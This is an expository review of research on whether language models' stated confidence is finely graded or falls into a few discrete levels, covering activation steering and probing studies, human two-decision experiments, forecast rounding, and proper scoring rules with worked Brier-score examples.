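Token probabilities predicted Gemma's stated confidence poorly, which suggests that it is not a readout of them. Kumaran and colleagues combined six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their mean and minimum, and explained only 10.0 percent of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The line-break activations explained a further 38 percent. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under a different prompt layout explained 40 percent, so noise in the ratings is not the main reason that token probabilities explained so little.

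Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. Their result shows that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities, but a richer evaluation does not necessarily predict correctness better. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the variance in the ratings that token probabilities don't explain could come from the topic of the question or from habits of expression.

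The experiments provide little evidence for or against discrete confidence levels. The steering vector contrasts the two most extreme classes, the steered and swapped answers came from the top three and bottom three classes, and the results are averages over hundreds of answers. The swap experiment does not show whether a donor rated "Likely" pushes another answer to exactly "Likely" or only some way towards it.

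In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the line-break activations with the average of 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. On a simple graded scale, that average should mean medium confidence. They write in the paper's methods that it does not, just as averaging the words "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". If they are right, confidence does not lie on a simple line from low to high. However, they give no data for this claim. They report how often the rating changed but not which class replaced it, although that result would be easy to obtain.

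Strong steering could also make the model's confidence look more graded than it is, by producing intermediate states that the model never reaches in ordinary use. The paper says its interventions kept activations within their natural range, but its figures show the stronger of the two main steering settings moving them slightly outside it. The same steering at the neighbouring token had no effect, which rules out general disruption as an explanation for the results but not this possibility.

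### Separate directions and average steering curves

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar studied how stated confidence relates to accuracy inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model solved each question in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when told to rate itself without solving the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55 percent of the variance on new questions and the second up to 85 percent. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular.

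In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two related quantities can have perpendicular probe directions, so Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted confidence, the separation was less complete, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent, depending on the layer.

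They then steered the models along the confidence direction. These are some of the resulting averages of stated confidence, in percent:

| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | No steering | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Mistral-7B, competition maths | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
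| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after post-training | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.8 |

Miao and Ungar describe the base models' curves (the first three rows) as approximately linear. This fits Llama well, but Mistral's average stays flat and then jumps by 24 points. The jump may be noise, since Mistral's curve rises fairly steadily on trivia questions and the table has no error bars.

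In the post-trained Llama, by contrast, the average jumps from 39 to 86 between two neighbouring settings and then barely moves. In log-odds, the jump is 2.2 and each later step is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the percentage scale does not explain it. Of all the results in these studies, this one looks most like the response expected from discrete encoding, but it could also mean that a vector taken from the base model fits the post-trained model badly. The post-trained versions of Qwen and Mistral show smaller jumps at other settings.

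None of these curves can distinguish between the hypotheses, because each point is a mean over many ratings. The models also sampled their ratings at temperature 1, so a mean of 55 could come from ratings near 55 or from a mixture of 20s and 90s. Listing the individual ratings at each steering strength would show which.

Miao and Ungar's method for correcting overconfidence relies on the same averaging. For each question, a probe estimates the model's chance of success, and the researchers choose the steering strength that should bring average stated confidence to that level. They then take the mean of 50 ratings. On competition maths, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. But a mean of 50 ratings can take values that no single rating has, so these results do not show that a model can give a finely graded number in one reply.

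### Solving and rating in one pass

The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the task. To compare tasks, Miao and Ungar used a simpler method than the probes. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activation when confidence or accuracy was low from the average when it was high. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt told it to rate and solve in the same reply, the similarity was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63, so activations associated with high stated confidence resembled those associated with low accuracy.

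Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for engagement with it. That explanation is doubtful because their prompt told the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, and the main analysis used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to cause the reversal. The reversal appeared in a single base model, and the two figures come from different layers, 15 and 21.

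The reversal still means that a direction that tracks confidence under one prompt may track something else under another, so researchers looking for discrete levels have to find the direction under the prompt they are studying. Miao and Ungar had the model solve and rate in separate runs because steering under the combined prompt also lowered its accuracy.

### Components that raise stated confidence

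The high numbers may come from a small part of the network. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for that part in two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning the model favoured its own wrong answer over the right one.

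The researchers traced the difference to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Most were MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. A subnetwork with less than 0.6 percent of the model's connections reproduced at least 70 percent of the effect, and cutting those connections removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high ratings. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions, and they responded to the model's answer mostly regardless of whether it was correct.

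Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten most important components, either by subtracting a vector from their output or by replacing the output with an average. Calibration improved dramatically. These are some of their results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
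| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Replacement by average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

An ECE of 0.018 would be excellent if the ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier scores suggest that they mostly did not. If a model is right with frequency a and states the same confidence c every time, its Brier score is

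a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

If a model reports the same confidence c on every answer and its accuracy is a, its Brier score is lowest when c = a, where it equals a(1 − a). At 20 percent accuracy this is 0.16, almost exactly Llama's Brier score at its lowest ECE, so Llama would have scored about as well by reporting 20 percent confidence on every answer.

This inference assumes that Llama's accuracy is about 20 percent, which is consistent with its scores before the intervention. A model with 20 percent accuracy that always stated 77 percent confidence would have an ECE of 0.57 and a Brier score of 0.485. Steering at strength 0.5 has a worse ECE, but its Brier score of 0.146 is lower than any constant confidence could achieve at that accuracy. This milder steering apparently kept some of the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which stronger steering destroyed.

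Qwen's results at strength 0.8 follow a different pattern, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.170 each. When a model states zero confidence in every answer, both measures equal its accuracy, so these scores suggest that Qwen was stating confidence near zero and was right about 17 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the best constant confidence would give a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen's Brier score at strength 0.5 was 0.130, so the moderate setting seems to have left some useful variation here too.

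The near-perfect ECE is therefore not evidence of a finely graded signal beneath the overconfidence. A standard correction that only relabels the written numbers reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on the same questions. There is better support for the finding that late components push the model towards high numbers at the position where it selects its rating. This would be consistent with late layers distorting a graded signal, but Zhao and colleagues did not examine whether the signal reaching those components was graded.

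### Graded evidence behind a choice

Token probabilities explain little of stated confidence, but they are a kind of confidence in the chosen answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked what these probabilities represent. They used tasks with two possible answers, such as which of two circles is larger, and measured the difference between the answers' logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of one answer against the other, so a difference of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for the higher-scoring answer.

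The test comes from research on decisions in animals and people. Suppose an observer receives evidence

d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the true strength of the evidence for one option and ε is random noise. The observer picks that option if d is positive and the other if d is negative, and its confidence grows with the size of d. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

| True evidence Δ | Share of wrong choices | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
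|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Stronger evidence raises confidence in correct choices and lowers it in errors. An error on an easy problem requires noise large enough to overturn strong evidence, and such noise usually pushes d only just past zero, so confidence is low. When confidence is plotted against the strength of the evidence, the lines for correct choices and errors start together and move apart. A score that reflected only how easy a problem looked would rise for both.

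A model gives the same logits every time it processes the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues created something like noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the circles, while keeping the difference in size fixed.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced the folded X on all three visual tasks (contrast, size and shape). On contrast, each additional unit of evidence raised the size of the logit difference by 8.08 when the model was right and lowered it by 1.11 when it was wrong. Among images with similarly strong evidence, accuracy was higher when the logit difference was larger. Two Gemma models and Google's Gemini Flash 3 mostly gave the same results. The exception was Gemma 3 12B on contrast, where the size of the logit difference on wrong answers stayed flat as evidence increased. The researchers left out one task for Gemma 4 because the model's accuracy on it was close to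 chance.

The pattern also appeared when models compared the populations of two cities from memory. Qwen was right only 62 percent of the time, yet the logit difference rose with the population ratio on correct answers and fell on errors. The full pattern did not appear on CLEVR, where models answered questions about blurred pictures of objects, because the error lines were flat or rising instead of falling. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no clear prediction here and the result is not evidence for or against it.

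These findings are good evidence that the signal behind a choice is graded. The average logit difference changed almost linearly with the evidence on the main tasks, and its variation among equally hard cases helped predict whether the answer was correct. But the findings do not show that the signal is a probability. Raw strength of evidence would pass the same tests, because any steadily increasing function of d gives the same pattern. Distinguishing the two requires changing the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. If the signal is a probability, the same logit difference should correspond to the same accuracy on reliable and unreliable images.

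The results also concern a model's confidence in a choice, which differs from the number it writes when asked how sure it is. A model could use a graded signal to choose an answer and still convert that signal into a few levels when it evaluates the answer.

### Confidence that controls whether a model answers

Models can act on confidence without stating it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports experiments in which models could answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. The chance that OpenAI's GPT-4o would abstain fell gradually as the calibrated token probability of its answer rose, by about 12 points for each 10-point rise. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was 77 percent.

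Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate fell from 66.5 percent when it was steered most strongly towards low confidence to 7.0 percent when it was steered most strongly towards high confidence. The study attributes 67 percent of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

That is strong evidence that the steered direction controls the decision, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being right. The researchers built the vector by contrasting cases where the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining was large with cases where it was small. Adding it could directly favour answering over abstaining, regardless of the model's estimate of its own accuracy. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, accuracy on those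 questions fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen used the logit difference similarly on the contrast task. They told Qwen to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60 percent chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7 percent of its answers, although 91 percent of those were right. Its decisions matched a simple cut-off on the logit difference in 91.6 percent of cases. The model apparently used a graded signal consistently but did not map it correctly to the 60 percent threshold.

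Abstention could also reveal bands, without the model having to write a confidence number. The study that steered Gemma had models abstain below thresholds from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. A model with internal levels at only 50, 95 and 99 would answer the same questions at thresholds of 60, 70, 80 and 90, because no question would have a confidence between 50 and 95. A model with graded confidence would abstain on a few more questions at each step. The study fitted smooth curves to the decisions, but a question-by-question analysis using the same design would show any range of thresholds over which the decisions stayed the same.

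### How many dimensions the signal occupies

Clumps are much easier to find in a few dimensions than in thousands. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how many dimensions separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model right and wrong answers to the same questions and recorded the activations at the last token. Detecting which answers were correct worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions, and using more made it worse.

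In five of the models, the researchers also exchanged part of the activations between correct and incorrect answers and checked whether the predicted correctness switched. The best result required at most five dimensions. This small number neither implies discrete levels nor rules them out, because separate levels can lie along a single line and a continuous quantity can trace a curve through five dimensions.

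Cho and colleagues came close to testing for clumps. They represented the correct answers by one central point and the incorrect answers by another, then tried two or three points for each group. The extra points lowered AUROC by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, and they conclude that each group forms a single cloud. But they grouped the answers by correctness and supplied them to the models, so levels of stated confidence could still exist. The extra points may also have picked up differences in topic, which would lower AUROC whether or not the groups had levels.

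Their results add to the evidence that correctness and stated confidence are separate signals. A correctness probe trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on others, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66, but Miao and Ungar's confidence vector, built from maths problems, also changed confidence ratings on trivia and general knowledge. Stated confidence seems to depend on a fairly general mechanism, while the activations that distinguish correct answers vary more between kinds of question.

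### A direct test for discrete levels

There is fairly strong evidence that the signal behind a choice between two answers is graded. The evidence that stated confidence is graded is weaker, because the steering results are mostly smooth, and only when averaged. None of these studies was designed to test for discrete levels. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people and used a two-decision test, described in the next section. Researchers can examine the stored signal directly in open models.

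The line break after the answer is a good place to look for stored confidence. If the prompt describes the rating scale only after that point, the activations there are the same for every scale. Researchers could therefore have a model report its confidence from the same stored state on scales of 0–9, 0–20 and 0–100. If the levels it wrote changed with the scale, at least part of the bunching seen in counts of model output would have to arise after the confidence was stored.

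The questions should increase in difficulty by small steps, with a similar number of questions at each step. Comparisons of city populations would work. Researchers could find the confidence direction from answers with very high and very low ratings, then plot new answers of every kind individually along it. They should not fit the direction to all the written numbers, because those numbers already cluster and the fit could reproduce the clusters. Separate clusters along the direction would favour discrete encoding.

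The most informative comparison would be among answers that received the same number. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 95. If it stored finely graded confidence, answers further along the confidence direction in its activations should be more likely to get 99 than 90 when the prompt or scale changes slightly. If it stored only a band, the remaining variation along that direction would be noise and would not predict the new rating. The new rating would be a better outcome to predict than correctness alone, because activations contain information about accuracy that is not reflected in stated confidence.

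Researchers would then steer single answers in small steps to test how the model handles intermediate states. They would measure the activations several layers after each push, before the model writes anything. If confidence is encoded discretely, small pushes should fade as the activations return to the nearest level, and a slightly larger push should move them to the next one. If the encoding is graded, every push should leave a proportionate change.

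The results could show a continuous spread at the line break but clumps at the colon. The model would then represent confidence more finely than it reports it, and a probe or a better way of asking could recover the finer values. If the clumps were already present at the line break and also appeared in the other stores, changing the scale would only relabel the same few levels.

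## Studies of people: discrete confidence and the use of precise numbers

People also favour round numbers when they rate their confidence, so their ratings don't show how fine-grained that confidence is. The psychologists Andrei Gorea, Matteo Lisi and Gianluigi Mongillo avoided this problem with an experiment in which participants give no ratings. Participants make two decisions in a row, and the way they make the second shows how sure they were of the first.

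### The two-decision experiment

Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, used a simple version of the task. Participants see two clouds of dots and say which has more dots. They then judge a second pair without learning whether their first answer was correct. They know that the cloud with more dots in this pair is on the right if their first answer was correct and on the left if it was wrong.

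Someone who is certain of the first answer can choose "right" without looking at the new pair, while someone who guessed gets no help from the rule. Everyone in between should lean towards "right", and the size of the lean shows how confident they are in the first answer.

Let c be that confidence, r the difference the participant perceives in the new pair (positive if the right cloud seems fuller) and σ the standard deviation of the noise in their perception. An ideal participant chooses "right" whenever

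r > −σ × z(c)

where z, as in the formula for d′, converts a probability into standard deviations. At 50 percent confidence the threshold is zero. At 75 percent, the left cloud has to seem fuller by more than 0.67σ before the participant chooses "left". At 95 percent it takes 1.64σ, and at 99 percent 2.33σ. Graded confidence gives a continuous range of thresholds, while a person with only two confidence levels has only two.

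Perception is noisy, so a single choice cannot reveal the threshold. Researchers fit models to hundreds of choices and compare how well each model predicts those choices. The models can be hard to tell apart because averaging over many trials can make discrete levels look graded, as in the steering experiments. Their predictions differ most when the first pair is easy. As it gets easier still, an ideal participant's lean keeps growing, while a two-level participant's lean stops growing.

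In *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo reported early results from nine people. A model with two or three confidence levels predicted their choices better than an ideal Bayesian observer, which treats confidence as an exact probability. A later preprint by Lisi, Mongillo and Gorea, *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, put the maximum at four levels. The full paper with the same title, by Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020), found that participants used their confidence to improve the second of two successive decisions, though less than an ideal observer would. A model with a few discrete levels again explained their behaviour better. The paper suggests that people may base confidence on a single best estimate of what they saw, without representing how probable the alternatives are.

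In *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, the lead author writes that one bit of information, high or low, was enough to account for how participants used their confidence. He also says he found a flaw late in the revisions, while preparing the data and code for release, and the team had to collect more data.

A better fit than the ideal observer's is weak evidence for discrete confidence levels, because people can depart from the ideal in other ways. Someone whose confidence is finely graded but always too low would also lean too little after an easy first pair, and the preprint found that most participants were underconfident.

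The 2025 study compared two graded explanations. People might consistently misjudge how noisy their own perception is, or their estimate of that noise might vary from trial to trial. The researchers reanalysed two published datasets and ran new studies with 21 and 23 participants. Some questions used dots, and others were about which of two countries had the higher GDP per person. Participants were clearly underconfident on the dot questions. This bias was small or absent on the GDP questions, but confidence was noisier there. Consistent misjudgment explained the choices better overall, and its advantage was about twice as large on perceptual tasks. The study did not fit a model with discrete levels, so it doesn't show whether one would have explained the choices better.

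### Choices and ratings from the same people

People may also fail to use confidence they have. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* (Constant, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), 21 people made two decisions about moving dots in each trial and then rated their confidence in the second. The first display was clearer in some trials, and the second was clearer in others. An ideal observer would do equally well on the second decision in both cases, because the total information is the same. At the middle level of difficulty, participants were right 79 percent of the time when the second display was clearer and 76 percent when the first was, so they were neglecting some of the information from the first decision.

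They neglected less of it in their ratings. The same was true in another experiment, where participants had to wait two seconds before the second decision, so a lack of time does not explain the difference.

In a third experiment, 20 people read the probability, from 60 to 90 percent, that the dots would move in a given direction, and then made a single decision. Constant and colleagues estimated how much people neglected this information, on a scale where 1 is ideal use and higher values mean more neglect. The estimate was 3.20 for decisions and 1.86 for confidence ratings. People therefore underused the probability even when it was shown to them as a number. Some of the shortfall in the two-decision experiment may therefore come from how people make the second choice, rather than from how finely they represent their confidence in the first.

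### Graded, near-Bayesian confidence

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from confidence ratings. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) showed 26 people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. Participants said which display contained the one patch with slightly higher contrast, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

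The researchers compared three formulas that people might use to compute confidence:

- the difference between the signals from the two displays
- the strength of the signal from the chosen display alone
- the probability of being right, given both signals

For the 11 people who decided first and then rated their confidence, the data overwhelmingly favoured the probability formula, by a factor of about 10²⁵ if they all used the same formula. The other 15 gave their decision and confidence in one response, by moving a marker left or right along a line. The probability formula was the better fit for about half of them, and the strength of the chosen signal was for the rest. Both groups saw the same displays, so the response format alone was enough to change the result.

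Aitchison and colleagues assumed that people compute a continuous confidence value and then divide it into six ratings. They tested which formula produces the value, but not whether the value is continuous. A person with three internal levels could still use all six ratings by choosing randomly between neighbouring ones, so the study does not contradict the two-decision results as directly as it may seem to.

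Confidence can also be graded without being Bayesian. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, gave people more than two options and found that their confidence ratings did not follow the probability of being right. They suggest that people may feel less sure when the two most probable options are close. If so, a person would be less confident with probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 percent than with 50, 25 and 25, although the best option has a 50 percent chance in both cases.

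Xue (2024) tested whether people adjust their confidence when they know how hard a task is. The same strength of evidence should justify more confidence on an easier task. In a standard model of a two-way choice, doubling the separation between the two kinds of stimulus halves the evidence needed for 90 percent confidence. But people barely changed how much evidence they required. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022) fitted a large collection of published data very well with a model in which people have a noisy estimate of their own reliability.

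The ideal Bayesian observer often fits people's choices worse than other models do, including graded ones. The case for discrete levels would be stronger if a discrete model fit the same choices better than a noisy, biased, graded one. For now, a few levels are enough to describe how people use confidence in quick perceptual decisions, but it is much less clear that people have only a few levels in general.

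### What rounding costs forecasters

Precise percentages can convey differences in people's confidence that a few broad levels would lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), for example, uses "very likely" for both an 80% and a 95% probability.

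Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters the most. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), found that the benefit of precision was associated with skill, effort, experience and training. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that even mediocre forecasters' Brier scores get significantly worse when their forecasts are put into seven bins, and so disagrees with readers who concluded that these forecasters lose nothing by rounding. Lewis also notes that rounding errors carry over into later calculations. For example, rounding a 12 percent risk of famine to 10 percent makes any estimate of the value of preventing the famine a sixth too low.

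Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The 2015 draft found that the loss from rounding did not depend on extreme forecasts, so precision seems to help in the middle of the scale too. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* criticises equal-width bins for this kind of analysis because they treat 96 and 99.99999 percent as about as similar as 51 and 55 percent. In log-odds, the first gap is about 12.9 and the second is about 0.16.

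Rounding to seven bins makes people's forecasts worse, even though people have two to four levels of confidence according to the two-decision experiment. The tasks are very different, since forecasters can spend days on a question, look up how often similar events happened and do arithmetic. Both findings could also be true of the same person. A forecaster who only ever says 3 or 88 percent, and is well calibrated, has two levels. Rounding to the middle of seven equal bins would change these to 7 and 93 percent, which makes the forecasts worse but keeps the two levels separate.

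Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* cites a more direct sign that people can make fine distinctions between probabilities. When superforecasters, the top performers in such tournaments, say 23 percent, the event happens closer to 23 than to 20 percent of the time. But if this result comes from pooled forecasts, it could arise because some people habitually say 20 percent and others, forecasting slightly more likely events, say 23. It would be better to test whether an individual forecaster's 23 percent predictions come true more often than their 20 percent predictions.

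### How readers interpret words and percentages

The case for precise numbers depends on how they affect readers as well as on their accuracy. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe a common defence of vague language in national security, that overly precise probabilities could bias analysts or the people they advise.

Vague words also carry a risk, because readers can misunderstand them. Friedman and colleagues cite an account of the US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had used the word "fair" in their assessment. Years later, one of the generals involved still regretted not insisting on figures, and thought the misreading of "fair" had been one of the project's main misunderstandings.

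Astral Codex Ten argues that adding more phrases, such as "very unlikely" and "extraordinarily unlikely", only helps if everyone knows what each one means, while a percentage needs no such explanation. A reader may want to act differently on a 5 percent chance and a 25 percent chance, but "unlikely" covers both. The argument seems right about a percentage's central value, but not about the range that readers imagine around it.

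Readers also seem to treat AI systems differently from people. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) summarises two findings. Steyvers and colleagues found that users were more confident in language models' answers than the models' token probabilities justified. Colombatto and Fleming found that people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to another person even when both gave the same answer.

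If this extends to explicit confidence statements, readers may take "very likely" from a chatbot to mean a higher probability than "very likely" from a colleague. Wording that works for human experts could then mislead readers when a model uses it. A simple study could test this by showing people the same answers with the same phrase or percentage, varying whether the source is a person or a model, and asking how many such answers out of 100 they expect to be right.

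### Using the two-decision test on language models

The number of confidence levels people have is only weak evidence of how many language models have. Cash and colleagues note that people judge their confidence partly by how easily an answer comes to mind, and argue that chatbots almost certainly lack such cues. The experiments on Gemma's activations make this less certain, because they show that the model computes something about its confidence as it processes an answer. The mechanisms in people and models could still differ enough to give a model many more levels than a person, or fewer.

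Comparing calibration is also inconclusive. Cash and colleagues had 502 people and two chatbots predict American football games in late 2023 and estimate how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT's average estimate of 67.1 percent was close to its accuracy of 66.4 percent. In a typical week its estimate was off by 9.4 points, compared with 15.7 for people. But there were only 12 to 16 games a week, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ChatGPT's accuracy would be off by about 10 points by chance. ChatGPT's estimates also had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points between weeks, so always saying "two-thirds" would have worked about as well.

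The two-decision method is more useful, and easier to apply to models than to people. A researcher could ask a model a question and then give it another with options A and B, explaining that A is correct if its first answer was right and B is correct if it was wrong. For a model that combines the information ideally,

log-odds of A = log-odds of A without the rule + ln(c / (1 − c))

where c is its confidence in the first answer. If the rule raises the log-odds of A by 2.94, for example, the implied confidence is 95 percent. Token probabilities give these log-odds directly, so the researcher can estimate confidence for each question instead of fitting a curve to hundreds of noisy choices. The model never writes a confidence number, so a habit of writing 95 cannot produce the result.

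The model should answer immediately, because written reasoning could reintroduce the round numbers ("I was about 95 percent sure, so..."). The researcher should also swap the roles of A and B, in case the model is biased toward one letter.

The results of Constant and colleagues suggest another check, because a model might underuse its confidence in the second decision, as people do, or respond to any probability in jumps. To test this, the researcher could tell the model that A has a 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent chance of being correct. If the log-odds rise gradually with these stated probabilities, but the model's own confidence shifts them by only two or three distinct amounts, the confidence it uses is probably discrete. If both the stated probabilities and the model's own confidence produce jumps, the coarseness could come from the way the model makes the second choice.

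## Theory: what is lost by reporting a probability as one of a few bands

If a model has a finely graded probability for every answer but can report only 50%, 95% or 99%, its reports contain less information than it has. How much this loss matters depends on how the model's confidence is scored, and comparing banded reports with exact ones is fair only if the model cannot improve its score by misreporting.

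### Scores that favour honest probabilities

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces such scores to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

Let p be the reported probability, q the true one, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule S(p, y) gives a loss for each combination. The expected loss is

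q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. For the Brier score, S(p, y) = (p − y)², the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a model reports probability p for an answer whose chance of being right is q, its expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Misreporting raises the expected penalty by the squared gap between p and q. A model that reports 95 percent for an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to its expected penalty.

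Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the loss is the absolute difference between p and y, the expected loss is q + p(1 − 2q). At q = 0.6 this is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who is 60 percent sure does best by claiming certainty.

The "true probability" of an answer here means the fraction that are correct among all answers for which the model has the same evidence. Each answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it.

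### The two losses in a band

Take all the answers that a model labels p. Their true probabilities q differ, with mean m. The average extra Brier loss is the average of (p − q)². Writing p − q as (p − m) + (m − q) and squaring gives

average of (p − q)² = (p − m)² + average of (q − m)²

The cross term disappears because m − q averages to zero. So the loss is the squared gap between the label and the band's mean, plus the variance of the true probabilities within the band. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the first part calibration loss and the second grouping loss.

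Relabelling a band with its hit rate removes all of the calibration loss and none of the grouping loss. No other label does better, whether the loss is measured by the Brier score or any other proper score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a remainder, and that the remainder is the lowest loss any relabelling of the same groups can reach.

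Grouping loss is hard to detect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a group of people a 60 percent risk of cancer, and 60 percent of them have it. The group could still combine people who all have cancer with people whose risk is only 20 percent. To detect this, they divide cases with the same score into subgroups and compare how often the predicted outcome occurs in each, which gives a lower limit on the grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models. If the answers a model labeled 95 percent were split equally between history and law, and were right 95 percent of the time on history and 75 percent on law, relabeling them all 85 percent would make them perfectly calibrated but leave a grouping loss of at least 0.01.

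### A worked example with 50, 95 and 99

Suppose a model's true probabilities are uniform between 50 and 100 percent, and it rounds each to the nearest of 50, 95 and 99. The cut-offs are halfway between the labels, at 72.5 and 97 percent. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, so both losses are easy to compute. The last two columns show how much each band adds to the overall average.

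| Label | True probabilities | Share of answers | Hit rate | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50–72.5% | 45% | 61.25% | 0.0057 | 0.0019 |
| 95 | 72.5–97% | 49% | 84.75% | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |
| 99 | 97–100% | 6% | 98.5% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| All | 50–100% | 100% | 75% | 0.0108 | 0.0044 |

Reporting the exact probability q would give a Brier score of 0.1667, the average of q(1 − q). The three labels raise it to 0.1819. Changing their values to 61.25, 84.75 and 98.5 percent lowers it to 0.1710, so 71 percent of the extra loss comes from the labels having the wrong values and 29 percent from having only three labels.

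A model that wrote 75 on every answer would score 0.1875. Exact probabilities improve on that by 0.0208. The relabelled bands keep 79 percent of this improvement, compared with only 27 percent for the original labels. The improvement from relabelled bands is the resolution introduced in the first section, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that it equals the variance of the relabelled confidence.

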